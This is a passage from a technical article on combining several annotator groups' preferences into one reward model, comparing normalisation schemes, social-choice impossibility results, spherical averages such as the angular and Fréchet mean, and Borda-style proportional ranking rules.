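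Cotton-Barratt and colleagues face the same problem with moral theories, because the variance of a theory's verdicts depends on how likely each option is. They recommend a fixed prior distribution over options. If the distribution changed as a person learned more, the person might choose an option knowing they would later regret it. For reward models, the equivalent is fixing the set of responses before training starts. This prevents drift, but someone still has to choose the set, and the groups may have conflicting interests in that choice.

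Metrics for comparing reward functions in reinforcement learning also remove scale. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. EPIC removes terms that cannot affect which behaviour is best, then computes √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards over a distribution that the user chooses. For A and B with uncorrelated features of equal variance, ρ is −0.5, so the distance is 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) generalise this method in *STARC*. They remove the same kinds of terms, divide each reward by a norm and measure the distance between the results. They prove that this distance gives an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss from optimising one reward when the other is correct.

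These metrics support standardising rewards before comparing them, but they are weaker evidence for standardising before averaging. A comparison can ignore scale because rescaling a single reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. When a developer adds up several groups' rewards, however, their relative scales can affect which behaviour is best.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Economists have studied the same problem with utilities. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 concerns rules that combine individual rankings. In 1970 Amartya Sen extended it to cardinal utilities, which also show how large one person's preference between two options is relative to that person's other preferences. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, states Sen's result for rules that turn every possible combination of welfare functions into a collective ranking. With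 at least two people and three options, no such rule meets all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- No single person's ranking always decides the collective one.
- The collective order of x and y depends only on the welfare numbers that people assign to x and y.
- The ranking stays the same if one person's welfare function is multiplied by a positive number or has a constant added to it.

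The third condition is a version of Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the fourth, scales are not comparable between people. Sen (1999), in his Nobel lecture *The Possibility of Social Choice*, says that using cardinal utilities does not change Arrow's theorem if they cannot be compared between people.

Two numbers on an arbitrary scale convey only an order. Suppose a person gives x a welfare of 3 and y a welfare of 5. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant can turn these into 0 and 1, or into 0 and 1,000. A rule that may use only these two numbers, and must give the same answer after any such change, can use only the fact that the person prefers y. Such a rule depends only on rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies.

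Sen's theorem covers all possible welfare functions, and linear rewards are a narrower class, so the impossibility result does not automatically apply to them. But the same reasoning shows that a rule for reward vectors that meets the last two conditions can use only the sign of each group's score difference, which means it decides each pair by some kind of vote.

The normalised mean uses more than signs, so it violates independence. In the earlier pair, response x has one more unit of detail and one less unit of plainness than response y. Group A scores x higher by 1, and group B scores it lower by 1.37. The normalised mean puts x ahead by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.37 = 0.05. If A's vector is (2, 1) instead of (1, 0), A still scores x higher by 2 − 1 = 1, and B's scores are unchanged. But A's vector now has length 2.24, so normalising reduces A's lead for x to 0.45, which puts y ahead by 0.28 overall.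 A change in A's preferences over other pairs has reversed the collective order of x and y. The raw average puts x ahead by 0.05 in both cases. It satisfies independence but depends on the groups' relative scales.

Giving up independence may be reasonable if strength of preference is to count. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) argue in *Relative Utilitarianism* that evidence about whether one person's preference between two options is stronger than another's must come from how both people compare these with other options. Arrow came to accept a similar point. Baccelli quotes him as saying in 1967 that irrelevant alternatives may allow "empirically meaningful interpersonal comparisons".

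Dhillon and Mertens study relative utilitarianism, which gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, then adds the utilities. For reward vectors, this means dividing each one by its range. They consider preferences over lotteries and weaken Arrow's conditions, mainly by dropping the part of independence that makes the collective ranking ignore changes in the intensity of preferences. Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that meets the weakened conditions. Under it, moving one percentage point of probability from a person's worst option to their best adds 0.01 to the total, whoever the person is.

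Baccelli says that Dhillon and Mertens took their theorem to disprove the claim that social choice needs comparisons between people. He thinks it is a weak counterexample. Suppose x is 1 unit better than y for someone whose scores range over 4 units. The difference is a quarter of the range whatever the units are, so one can compare it with the corresponding fraction for someone else. Relative utilitarianism adds up these fractions. Ranking x and y this way requires each person's range as well as their scores for x and y, but independence rules out using the range.

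Baccelli's argument applies to every choice of N. Dividing each group's reward by N, a quantity computed from that reward, is a way of comparing the groups. The comparison doesn't depend on the original scales, but it does depend on the choice of N. Dhillon and Mertens's theorem supports using the range as N only if one accepts their other conditions.

Normalising also does not prevent strategic misreporting. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about the project that led to the article by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, notes that no normalisation that respects unanimity and avoids dictatorship is immune to lying. Under the normalised mean, a group gains nothing from the simplest lie, which is to exaggerate the strength of its preferences. In the two-group example, B also gains little by misreporting its direction, because its best lie, claiming to be at 132° instead of 120°,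 moves the normalised mean by less than one degree. But A can pretend to dislike plain wording and claim to be at −35°. If B answers truthfully, the normalised mean then points at 0°, exactly where A wants it, and the majority gets its own ranking in full.

### The case for equal variance

Sen objected in 1970 that setting everyone's worst option to 0 and best to 1 is only one of several symmetrical procedures. One could equally set the worst option to 0 and make the utilities of all the options add up to 1. If everyone has the same number of options, this gives each person the same gap between their average utility and their lowest.

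Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that some procedures treat people more evenly than others. Reversing someone's preferences should not change how much influence they have. Sen's alternative fails this test because reversal turns the gap between average and worst into the gap between best and average, which may be much larger or smaller. Length, standard deviation and range all pass, since none changes when a vector is reversed.

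They reject the range because it depends only on the two extremes. In one of their examples, Sophie has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism on which outcomes range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. Dividing by the range makes lying as bad on the second theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the first, so Sophie must tell the truth. She would have to do so even if her confidence in the second theory were 0.000001%.

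A similar imbalance can occur between annotator groups. Suppose one group cares only whether a response contains a swear word, and half the responses do. Its scores take two values, so their range is two standard deviations whatever the sample size. Another group's scores are normally distributed, with an expected range of about 6.5 standard deviations in a sample of 1,000 responses and 9.7 in a sample of a million. After dividing by the range, the first group's scores have a standard deviation 3.2 times the second group's in the smaller sample and 4.9 times in the larger one. Collecting more responses from the same source therefore shifts influence towards the first group.

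Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, or equivalently the standard deviation, and give two formal arguments for doing so. The first starts from a reward that gives all n options the same score, which has no influence on the decision. It measures the influence of any other reward by its distance from the nearest such constant reward. Euclidean distance gives √n times the standard deviation. Adding up the absolute differences instead gives a distance proportional to the average absolute deviation from the median, and taking only the largest difference gives half the range. The argument therefore supports equal variance only for someone who already prefers Euclidean distance, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say it is not enough on its own.

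Their other argument adapts the idea of voting power. Suppose a very small group, with population share p, is added before anyone knows what the rest of the population prefers. Let D be the difference between this group's normalised scores for two options. The group changes the collective ranking of the two options only if the others favour the opposite ranking by a margin smaller than about p·|D|. If all margins near zero are about equally likely, the chance that the group changes the ranking is proportional to |D|. When it does, it gains |D| by its own standards, so its expected gain is proportional to D². Averaged over all pairs of options, D² is twice the variance of the group's scores, so groups with equal variance have equal expected gains. Equal chances of changing the decision would instead require equal average values of |D|.

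This argument gives a clear sense in which groups with equal variance have equal influence, but it has two limits. First, it measures gains on the scale that the normalisation creates, so it shows that equal variance is consistent with its own standard of fairness, but it cannot show that the groups gain equally by an outside standard. Second, it assumes that nothing is known about the others' preferences. A minority facing a known majority with opposite views has much less chance of changing a decision than the calculation implies. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* is more cautious than the article and says that the project failed in a certain sense.

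Standardising separately within each choice, rather than over one large set, can produce cycles. Suppose three groups form 40%, 30% and 30% of the population and score three responses as follows.

| Response | Group 1 (40%) | Group 2 (30%) | Group 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If only two responses are available, standardising within the pair gives every group the same gap between them, so the larger side wins. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give an example with three responses in which the second beats the first by 70% to 30%, the third beats the second by 70% to 30%, and the first beats the third by 60% to 40%. They use it to show that every method of this kind can produce cycles. Standardising over one fixed set avoids cycles because it produces a single reward vector. It also lets a group care more about some prompts than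 others, for instance about medical questions more than about poems. Standardising separately for each prompt, as some methods of training language models do, removes these differences.

### The normalised mean as a statistic

Once each group g's preference direction is a vector u_g of length one, in original or whitened features, the weighted average R = Σ p_g u_g is a standard quantity in directional statistics called the resultant vector. Its direction is the normalised mean, and its length, the mean resultant length, measures consensus among the groups on a scale from 0 to 1.

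The squared length of R is the average cosine of the angle between two annotators drawn at random with replacement. In the two-group example, they come from the same group 52% of the time, with a cosine of 1, and from different groups 48% of the time, with a cosine of −0.5. The average is 0.28, so the mean resultant length is its square root, 0.53. In whitened features, the cosine is the correlation between the two annotators' scores.

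A mean resultant length near 1 means the groups' directions are almost the same. If it is near 0, their directions largely cancel, and a small change in the population shares can change the direction of the normalised mean a lot. At exactly 0, as with two equally large groups with opposite directions, the normalised mean is undefined. A developer who reports only the averaged reward vector, rescaled to length one, leaves out how closely the groups agree.

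The normalised mean is also the maximum-likelihood estimate of the central direction if the groups' directions follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which plays a role on the sphere similar to that of the normal distribution on a line. Its density at a direction u is proportional to exp(κ μ·u), where μ is the central direction and κ sets how tightly directions cluster around it. The average log-likelihood of the groups' directions is κ μ·R plus a term that does not depend on μ. For any positive κ, this is largest when μ points along R, which is the direction of the normalised mean. The mean resultant length then determines the estimate of κ, which is about 1.25 in the two-group example.

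This justification is strong if annotators share an underlying preference and their measured directions scatter around it, but much weaker if they form two distinct groups. The von Mises–Fisher distribution has a single peak, so fitting it to A and B treats their disagreement as random scatter around 41°, a direction neither group holds.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score*, use the same statistic to choose among several answers from a language model. They turn each answer into a vector of length one, average the vectors and select the answer closest to the average. They prove that, with equal weights, the direction of the average converges on the true central direction as the number of answers grows. This holds for any distribution whose mean vector is not zero, not only for von Mises–Fisher. When the answers form two equally tight clusters,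 the method tends to follow the larger one, which is useful if that cluster is more likely to be correct. This reason for following the larger group doesn't apply to preferences, because a smaller group isn't mistaken about what it wants.

Baharav and colleagues show that the normalised mean is the direction with the smallest weighted sum of squared straight-line distances to the groups' directions. If a group's direction is at an angle γ to the average, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 cos γ. This distance falls at a rate of 2 sin γ as the average turns towards the group, and that rate measures the group's pull. The pull is strongest at 90° and falls to zero at 180°. If 60% of annotators point one way and 40% point exactly the opposite way, the normalised mean is the majority's direction, and the minority disagrees with it on every pair. The angular mean minimises squared angles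 instead, so a group's pull is 2γ and keeps growing as the group gets further away.

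## The Fréchet mean on the unit sphere

The angular mean is a case of the Fréchet mean, a definition of "average" that works wherever one can measure distances between points. If points x_i have weights p_i that sum to one, their Fréchet mean is the point m that minimises

Σ p_i d(m, x_i)²,

where d is the distance. In ordinary space with straight-line distances, this gives the usual weighted average. For preference directions u_g on the unit sphere, d is the angle δ_g = arccos(m·u_g), and the minimiser is the angular mean. Geometers also call it the Riemannian centre of mass, and statisticians the intrinsic mean. It has long been in use in fields such as computer vision and medical imaging.

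### Averaging on a flat map

In general, no formula gives the solution to this minimisation. The standard method is to start with a guess, map the points onto the plane tangent to the sphere there, take their ordinary average, and map it back to the sphere as the next guess.

The flattening resembles a map of the world centred on the North Pole, on which every city appears at its true distance and bearing from the pole. Distances between two cities are distorted, but distances from the pole are right. The logarithm map does this for directions. It turns a direction u into an arrow that starts at the current guess m, points along the shortest route to u, and is as long as that route:

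log_m(u) = (δ / sin δ) (u − cos δ · m), with δ in radians.

The bracket removes from u the part that points along m. What remains has length sin δ, and the factor δ / sin δ stretches it to length δ. The exponential map goes back from the map to the globe. Starting at m, it travels along the sphere in the direction of an arrow v for a distance equal to the arrow's length:

exp_m(v) = cos(‖v‖) m + sin(‖v‖) v/‖v‖.

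If u is exactly opposite m, every route from m to u is equally short, so the logarithm is undefined.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Take the normalised mean as the first guess m.
2. Compute the arrow log_m(u_g) from m to each group's direction.
3. Average the arrows, weighting each by its group's population share, to get v.
4. Move to exp_m(v). If v was very short, stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

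In the two-group example, A (60%) points at 0° and B (40%) at 120°. The normalised mean is at 40.9°, so the arrow to A is 40.9° long in one direction and the arrow to B is 79.1° long in the other. Their weighted average is 0.4 × 79.1° − 0.6 × 40.9° = 7.1° towards B. The algorithm moves to 48.0° and stops, because the average arrow there is zero. One step is enough because a circle can be unrolled into a line without distortion.

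The Fréchet mean takes longer to compute on a sphere than on a circle. Suppose there is a third feature, the use of sources, and a third group, C, that cares only about that feature. Suppose also that A, B and C make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the population.

| Guess | Angle to A | Angle to B | Angle to C | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised mean | 43.1° | 84.0° | 65.4° | 6.5° |
| After one step | 49.4° | 77.7° | 64.2° | 0.7° |
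| After two steps | 50.1° | 77.0° | 64.1° | 0.1° |
| After three steps | 50.2° | 76.9° | 64.0° | under 0.1° |

Each step is about a ninth as long as the one before. *Lost in Interpolation* (Nigam, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same procedure inside a language model to merge the vectors of a few candidate words. They run three steps, and found that one or five worked about as well. Their setting is easier than most, since one candidate usually has most of the weight.

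### Why distant groups count for more

At the angular mean the weighted average of the arrows is zero, because otherwise moving along it would reduce the sum of squared angles. Writing this condition out with the formula for the logarithm gives

Σ p_g (δ_g / sin δ_g) u_g = c m, where c = Σ p_g δ_g cot δ_g.

If c is positive, the angular mean, like the normalised mean, points along a weighted sum of the groups' directions. Each group's weight is its population share multiplied by δ / sin δ, where δ is the angle between the group's direction and the angular mean.

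| Angle from the result | Extra factor |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 60° | 1.21 |
| 90° | 1.57 |
| 120° | 2.42 |
| 150° | 5.24 |
| 170° | 17.1 |

In the two-group example, the factor is 1.13 for A, which is 48° from the result, and 1.32 for B, which is 72° from it. The angular mean is therefore what the normalised mean would be if B made up 44% of the population instead of 40%. If B pointed at 170° instead of 120°, the equivalent share would be nearly 49%. The factors and the result depend on each other, so the calculation takes several iterations.

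Only differences between the factors matter, so the two means nearly coincide when every group is about equally far from the result and the factors are about equal. This is likely when groups want unrelated things and there are thousands of features, because unrelated directions are then almost perpendicular. The two means are also close when everyone roughly agrees. Baharav and colleagues computed both means for three sets of vectors fitted to real people's preferences about self-driving cars, food donation and kidney allocation. The average angle between two people was between 21° and 62°, but the two means were never much more than 1° apart. When the researchers kept only the two features on which people differed most, the gap grew to 10° for the cars, 22° for food donation and 3° for kidneys.

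### When there is a single answer

A minimiser always exists because the sum of squared angles is continuous on the sphere, which is closed and bounded. There may be several minimisers, and the sum can also have local minima that are not global.

The main guarantee is that if the groups' directions all lie in one open hemisphere, meaning less than 90° from some common centre, their angular mean is unique and lies in the same hemisphere. Afsari, Tron and Vidal (2012) restate this theorem of Afsari's in *On The Convergence of Gradient Descent*. Buss and Fillmore (2001) had earlier proved existence and uniqueness results for weighted averages on spheres in *Spherical Averages and Applications to Spherical Splines and Interpolation*.

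The groups' directions fit in an open hemisphere exactly when some change to a response would raise every group's reward. This is because a group's direction is less than 90° from a centre o exactly when its reward rises as the response's features move along o. Two groups always have such a change unless they are exactly opposed. Any number of groups have one if their vectors are linearly independent (no vector is a combination of the others), because one can then solve for a change that raises every group's reward by the same amount. With a few groups and thousands of features this will nearly always hold, although the shared change may be very slight. A developer can check the hemisphere condition with a linear program. The hemisphere condition also makes c positive, since the weighted sum and m then both have a positive component along o.

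Afsari and colleagues prove that, under the same condition, the algorithm converges to the angular mean from any starting point in the hemisphere that contains the groups, without leaving that hemisphere. An earlier proof required the algorithm to start at a point within 27° of every direction. The normalised mean is a valid starting point because the vectors being averaged all have a positive component along o, so their sum does too. Methods that use second derivatives can converge faster (Buss and Fillmore give one), but Afsari and colleagues warn that Newton's method may fail when the directions spread more than 45° from their centre.

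Even in the two-group example, a bad starting point can make the result worse for both groups. Suppose the algorithm starts at −90°. The shortest route to A is 90° forwards and the shortest route to B is 150° backwards, so their weighted average is 0.6 × 90° − 0.4 × 150° = −6°. The algorithm moves to −96° and stops at a local minimum, which agrees with A on 47% of pairs and with B on 20%. The true angular mean agrees with them on 73% and 60%. Afsari and colleagues give a similar example caused by a step almost twice the recommended length.

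On a circle, we can list the candidates for the Fréchet mean in advance. Hotz and Huckemann (2011), in *Intrinsic Means on the Circle*, show that with n equally weighted people, the candidates are the corners of a regular n-sided polygon. One corner is the ordinary average of the angles, and the others follow in steps of 360°/n. Once the angles are sorted, checking every candidate is quick. With unequal groups, the steps depend on the population shares. In the two-group example, the step is 40% of 360°, or 144°, which is the distance between 48° and −96°.

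No such list is available on higher-dimensional spheres. Eichfelder, Hotz and Wieditz (2018), in *An algorithm for computing Fréchet means on the sphere*, cover the ordinary sphere with triangles and calculate the lowest value the sum could take in each. They discard triangles that cannot contain the minimum and subdivide the rest. This finds every minimiser to a chosen accuracy without any condition on the data. However, the method is built for three features, and subdividing a sphere in thousands of dimensions would take far too long.

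### Preferences that all groups share

If every group prefers response x to response y, the angular mean does too. To prove this, let d = φ(x) − φ(y), so that u_g·d is positive for every group. Suppose that m·d is negative, which means that m ranks y first. Now reflect m in the plane perpendicular to d:

m′ = m − 2 (m·d / ‖d‖²) d.

The inner product of m′ with a group's direction is m·u_g − 2 (m·d)(u_g·d)/‖d‖². The product (m·d)(u_g·d) is negative, so m′·u_g is larger than m·u_g for every group. The reflected direction m′ is therefore closer than m to every group's direction and has a smaller sum of squared angles, so m is not the minimiser.

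The remaining case is that m is indifferent between x and y. Then taking the inner product of the first-order condition with d gives a sum of positive terms on the left and zero on the right, which is impossible. So m ranks x first.

The argument applies to every minimiser, even when there are several. Its reflection half uses only the fact that the total decreases when every angle decreases, so that half also applies to the normalised mean.

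If no group cares about the difference between x and y, reflecting m across the hyperplane of directions that score x and y equally leaves its angle to every group's direction unchanged. When the angular mean is unique, the reflection must therefore be m itself, so m also scores x and y equally. When there are several minimisers, the reflection can turn one into another, and the collective ranking can then depend on a difference that no group cares about.

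### Opposed groups

Exactly this happens when two groups want opposite things. Suppose group A (60%) wants more detail and nothing else, and group B (40%) wants less detail and nothing else. A direction at angle δ from A is at 180° − δ from B, so the sum to minimise is

0.6 δ² + 0.4 (180° − δ)²,

which is lowest at δ = 72°. Any direction 72° from A will do. With two features there are two of them, one that mostly rewards plain wording and one that mostly penalises it. On the ordinary sphere there is a whole circle, and with thousands of features a sphere of only one dimension less than the original. Eichfelder and colleagues used the equal-sized version of this case to test their algorithm, and there the minimisers are all the points on an equator.

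Each of these directions can be written as 0.31 a + 0.95 e, where a is A's direction and e is any unit vector perpendicular to a. The collective reward therefore puts about three times as much weight on e as on detail, the only thing either group cares about. Baharav and colleagues assume that a fixed tie-breaking scheme chooses among the minimisers. In practice, the algorithm's starting point or rounding errors could determine e.

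Errors in the fitted vectors will usually break the tie first. Suppose the groups really are opposed, but a small estimation error puts B's vector at 179° from A's. The angular mean is now unique and lies 71.6° from A, in the plane of the two fitted vectors. It has a weight of 0.95 on the direction of the estimation error. The normalised mean is 2° from A and has a weight of 0.03 on that direction.

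This odd behaviour arises because, when two groups disagree about every pair, the shares of pairs on which a collective ranking agrees with each group add up to 100%. To agree with B on 40% of pairs, a single linear reward must sometimes rank the less detailed response first and sometimes the more detailed one, so it has to depend on some other feature. That feature acts as a lottery with a 60% chance of following A. Using it to settle disputes might look harmless, since neither group cares about it.

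That defence is fair for ranking pairs, but weaker when the reward is used to train a language model, because training increases whatever the reward favours. With e as plain wording, the model would learn to write much more plainly and only slightly more elaborately, so training would mainly change a feature that was supposed to act as a coin toss. A developer who still wants the angular mean should at least choose e deliberately and treat an angle close to 180° between large groups as a warning.

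### Sudden jumps

When A and B point in nearly opposite directions, the angular mean is unique but unstable. Suppose B moves from 170° to 190°, changing its weight on plain wording from +0.17 to −0.17. At 170°, the angular mean is 40% of the way from A to B, at +68°. At 190°, the shorter route from A to B goes the other way round the circle, so the angular mean is at −68° and its weight on plain wording has changed from +0.93 to −0.93. The normalised mean moves only from +19° to −19°.

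| Direction of B | Angular mean | Normalised mean |
|---|---|---|
| 170° | +68° | +19° |
| 190° | −68° | −19° |
| Share of pairs reversed | 76% | 21% |

Group A agrees with the angular mean on 62% of pairs and group B on 43%, both before and after the jump, but each group agrees with it on different pairs than before. Checking only the agreement rates would therefore miss the jump. A developer who refits the reward every month might still find that the model's style had changed completely while the annotators had barely changed their minds.

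The extra factor δ / sin δ explains the instability. As B approaches 180°, the two groups' factors make their effective weights nearly equal, so their opposing vectors almost cancel and the mean takes the direction of the small remainder. With more than two features, B can pass close to the point opposite A without reaching it, and the angular mean then swings quickly around A instead of jumping.

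Jumps can also occur when no two groups are opposed. For example, with two features, three equally large groups could have directions at 0°, 120° and 240°. These directions cancel, so the normalised mean is undefined. The sum of squared angles has three minima, one at each group's direction. The group favoured by the tie-break agrees with the collective ranking on every pair, while the other two each agree on a third of pairs. If one group gains a single member, it becomes the favoured group. Eichfelder and colleagues use the equivalent arrangement on the ordinary sphere, with four points at the corners of a tetrahedron, which has four minimisers.

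### Slow convergence from samples

So far the groups' directions and population shares have been treated as known. If the annotators are a sample from a larger population, the angular mean of their individual directions has some sampling error. For an ordinary average of n observations this error shrinks like n^(−1/2), as does the error of the normalised mean unless the population's directions average to zero. The error of the angular mean can shrink much more slowly, which statisticians call smeariness.

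On a circle, the cause is people on the far side. Suppose the true mean is at 0° and a guess moves away from it by a small angle ε. Everyone's signed angle to the guess changes by ε, which on average pulls the guess back by ε. But for people almost exactly opposite, the shortest route now goes the other way round. They used to pull one way with a force of about 180° and now pull the other way with the same force. If f is the density of people opposite the mean, measured per radian, a share fε of them switches, and each switch changes the pull by 2π. The net pull back towards the mean is therefore

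(1 − 2πf) ε.

A population spread evenly around the circle has a density of 1/(2π). Hotz and Huckemann prove that the density f opposite a mean cannot exceed this, and that the sampling error is 1/(1 − 2πf) times that of an ordinary average. The error is twice as large if f is half the uniform density, and ten times as large if f is 90% of it. If f equals the uniform density, the error shrinks more slowly with the number of people n, at a rate such as n^(−1/4) or n^(−1/6), depending on how quickly the density falls away on either side of the point opposite the mean. Halving the error then takes 16 or 64 times as many people instead of four times.

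In one of Hotz and Huckemann's examples, 60% of people point at 0° and the other 40% are spread evenly over the opposite 144° of the circle. Every direction between −72° and +72° is then an angular mean. They drew 10,000 samples of 10,000 people from this population, and the sample means were spread almost evenly over the whole range, with extra peaks near its two ends. The normalised mean would be 0°, the direction of the clear majority.

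With more features, convergence can be slow even when nobody is on the far side. On a circle, a guess can only move towards or away from a person, but on a higher-dimensional sphere it can also move sideways, at right angles to the route to that person. With thousands of features, nearly every possible move is almost entirely sideways. After a small sideways move, a person at angle δ pulls the guess back in proportion to δ cot δ, which is 1 for someone very close to the mean, 0 at 90°, and −1.2 at 120°. Someone more than 90° away pushes the guess further out, because the surface is curved and the sideways move has brought the guess closer to them.

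Suppose 55% of people share one direction and the other 45% are spread evenly around it at an angle of 120°. With very many features, the pull back is about 0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 1.21, which is almost zero, even though nobody is within 60° of the point opposite the majority. Eltzner (2019), in *Geometrical Smeariness*, constructs distributions of this general kind with an error that shrinks like n^(−1/6), and attributes the effect to the curvature of the sphere. The empty region around the opposite point can grow with the dimension until it fills the whole opposite hemisphere. Tran (2019), in *Behavior of Fréchet mean and Central Limit Theorems on spheres*, finds that on spheres of dimension four or more, the same rate can occur when people's directions have a continuous density that is symmetric around the mean.

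An exact n^(−1/6) rate requires the pulls to balance perfectly, which they will not do in real populations. *A Smeary Central Limit Theorem for Manifolds* (Eltzner and Huckemann, 2018) notes that smeariness in this strict sense "almost never" occurs, but shows that populations close to the balance point are affected too. The paper also shows that the problem grows with dimension and is worst when there are many dimensions and few observations. This is the situation with a few hundred annotators who have thousands of features each. Nobody appears to have measured the effect on annotators' reward vectors. A developer could estimate it by resampling the annotators, recomputing the angular mean each time, and measuring how far it moves.

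Fitting one direction per group avoids part of the problem, because each direction then comes from many comparisons and only a few directions need averaging. It does not help if two groups have nearly opposite directions, because small errors in those directions then have the large effects described above.

### The spherical median

Not squaring the distances makes an average less sensitive to distant points. The spherical median minimises the weighted sum of angles, Σ p_g δ_g, so each member has the same pull, however distant their group is. Baharav and colleagues test the closely related geometric median, which minimises the sum of straight-line distances to points on the sphere. The table compares the pull of one member of a group under each rule. Its units differ from row to row, so values can be compared only within a row.

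| Rule | What it minimises | Pull at angle δ | 30° | 90° | 150° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised mean | squared straight-line distance | sin δ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Angular mean | squared angle | δ | 0.52 | 1.57 | 2.62 |
| Spherical median | angle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Geometric median | straight-line distance | cos(δ/2) | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.26 |

The median has a serious drawback for combining groups, because any direction shared by more than half the population is the median, however small the majority. In the two-group example, moving the result one degree away from A adds 0.6° to the total for A's members and subtracts at most 0.4° for B's. The median therefore stays at 0°, where A agrees with it on every pair and B on a third of them. The geometric median is also at 0°, for the same reason. With two equally large groups that are not opposed, every direction on the arc between them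 is a spherical median.

When Baharav and colleagues kept only the two most divisive features in the food-donation data, the geometric median was 33° from the angular mean. The share of pairs on which the worst-served participant agreed with the median was only 0.7 times that person's share of the population, compared with 2.8 times for the angular mean. In the kidney data, this ratio was higher for the median (4.5) than for the angular mean (3.3), so the median does not always treat the worst-off person badly when no majority holds identical views.

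Other rules lie between the median and the mean. Aftab, Hartley and Trumpf study averages that minimise the sum of the qth powers of the distances, where q = 1 gives the median and q = 2 the Fréchet mean. They compute each average by solving a series of weighted Fréchet-mean problems, updating the weights each time. In the two-group example, q = 1.5 puts the result at 37°, so A agrees with it on 79% of pairs and B on 54%.

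Whether to reduce the influence of distant directions depends on why they are distant. An annotator who clicks at random, or who misreads the instructions and marks the worse response each time, can have a fitted direction far from everyone else's, and the median limits the effect of such errors. But the fitted vectors of a minority with unusual preferences can look exactly the same. The angular mean gives both more influence the further away they are, so careless annotators have to be found and removed before averaging.

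## Voting on rankings or keeping several reward models

The raw average, the normalised mean and the angular mean each produce one reward vector, which ranks every set of responses. There are two main reasons not to merge the groups' vectors.

One is scale. A rule that uses only the groups' rankings needs neither a common scale nor whitened features.

The other is that, for some sets of responses, no single vector gives a ranking that partly satisfies each of two opposed groups. Suppose group A (60%) wants more detail and group B (40%) wants less. Five responses differ only in detail and are numbered from 1 (least detailed) to 5 (most detailed). Any vector that distinguishes them ranks them either from 5 to 1 or from 1 to 5, so the ranking agrees with one group on all ten pairs and with the other on none. The order 5, 1, 4, 2, 3 agrees with A on six pairs and with B on four, matching their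 population shares, but no linear reward can produce it.

Baharav and colleagues define individual proportionality as the requirement that a group with population share α agrees with the collective ranking on at least a share α of pairs. They prove that no fixed vector can guarantee this in every batch (a set of responses ranked together), because the responses in some batches lie almost on a line, as in the example. The problem is worst in small batches. If a batch contains m independently drawn responses, the gap between a group's agreement in that batch and its long-run average shrinks roughly like 1/√m.

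### Borda count and Proportional Sequential Borda

The Borda count ranks a batch in four steps:

1. Rank the m responses separately with each group's reward vector.
2. For each group, give a response one point for every response ranked below it, so that first place earns m − 1 points and last place none.
3. Multiply the points by the group's population share and add them up across groups.
4. Rank the responses by their totals.

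Take the original two groups, where A has the vector (1, 0) on detail and plainness and B has (−0.50, 0.87).

| Response | Detail | Plainness | A's ranking (60%) | B's ranking (40%) | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 1 | 1st | 3rd | 1.2 |
| y | 2 | 2 | 2nd | 1st | 1.4 |
| z | 1 | 1 | 3rd | 2nd | 0.4 |

The count puts y first, but x would beat y by 0.6 to 0.4 without z. Adding z changes the winner, even though both groups rank it below y, because B ranks z between y and x. B's preference for y over x then counts for two points instead of one. Each further response ranked like z would add 0.4 points to y's lead.

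Borda needs no common scale of reward because it measures how strongly a group prefers one response to another by the number of responses ranked between them. Whoever chooses the batch of responses therefore affects this measure, so Borda, like the normalised mean, violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Voting on each pair separately would avoid this problem but can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

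Borda also gives an opposed minority nothing. In the batch of five responses that differ only in detail, the totals are 2.4, 2.2, 2.0, 1.8 and 1.6 from most to least detailed, which is the majority's ranking in full. Lederer (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, designed Proportional Sequential Borda (PSB) to prevent this. It fills the ranking from the top:

1. Calculate the Borda totals and put the winner in the next free position.
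2. Remove the winner from the batch.
3. Reduce each group's weight in proportion to its contribution to the winner's total.
4. Repeat with the remaining responses and the new weights.

In the same batch, response 5 comes first. All its points come from A, so A's weight falls while B's does not, giving B more influence over the later positions. Basing the reduction on points is sensible because a group's points for the winner equal the number of pairs that are ordered as the group prefers when the winner is placed above the rest.

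Lederer proves that the PSB result agrees with a ranking of weight α on at least α·m(m − 1)/2 pairs, rounded down. With five responses, it must therefore agree with A on at least six of the ten pairs and with B on at least four. Because A and B disagree on every pair, it agrees with them on exactly six and four. In another example, with seven items and four input rankings, the bound for a ranking with 10% of the weight is two of the 21 pairs. The PSB result agrees with that ranking on four pairs, while the Kemeny rule, which minimises the weighted number of disagreements, returns the ranking's exact reverse.

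Rounding down matters when many people vote separately. A batch of ten responses has 45 pairs, so a ranking with less than 1/45 (2.2%) of the weight is guaranteed nothing. Even a large minority could lack a guarantee if its members' rankings all differ slightly. Lederer therefore proposes a variant, the Flow-adjusting Borda rule, which gives a guarantee to any set of rankings taken together. Fitting one vector per group also helps, because all members then share a ranking.

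More seriously, PSB always puts the ordinary Borda winner first, because it has not yet changed any weights. If users see only the top response, PSB gives the same result as Borda, and a minority opposed to the majority never gets its preferred response. PSB's proportionality is useful only when the lower positions matter, as in a list of recommendations.

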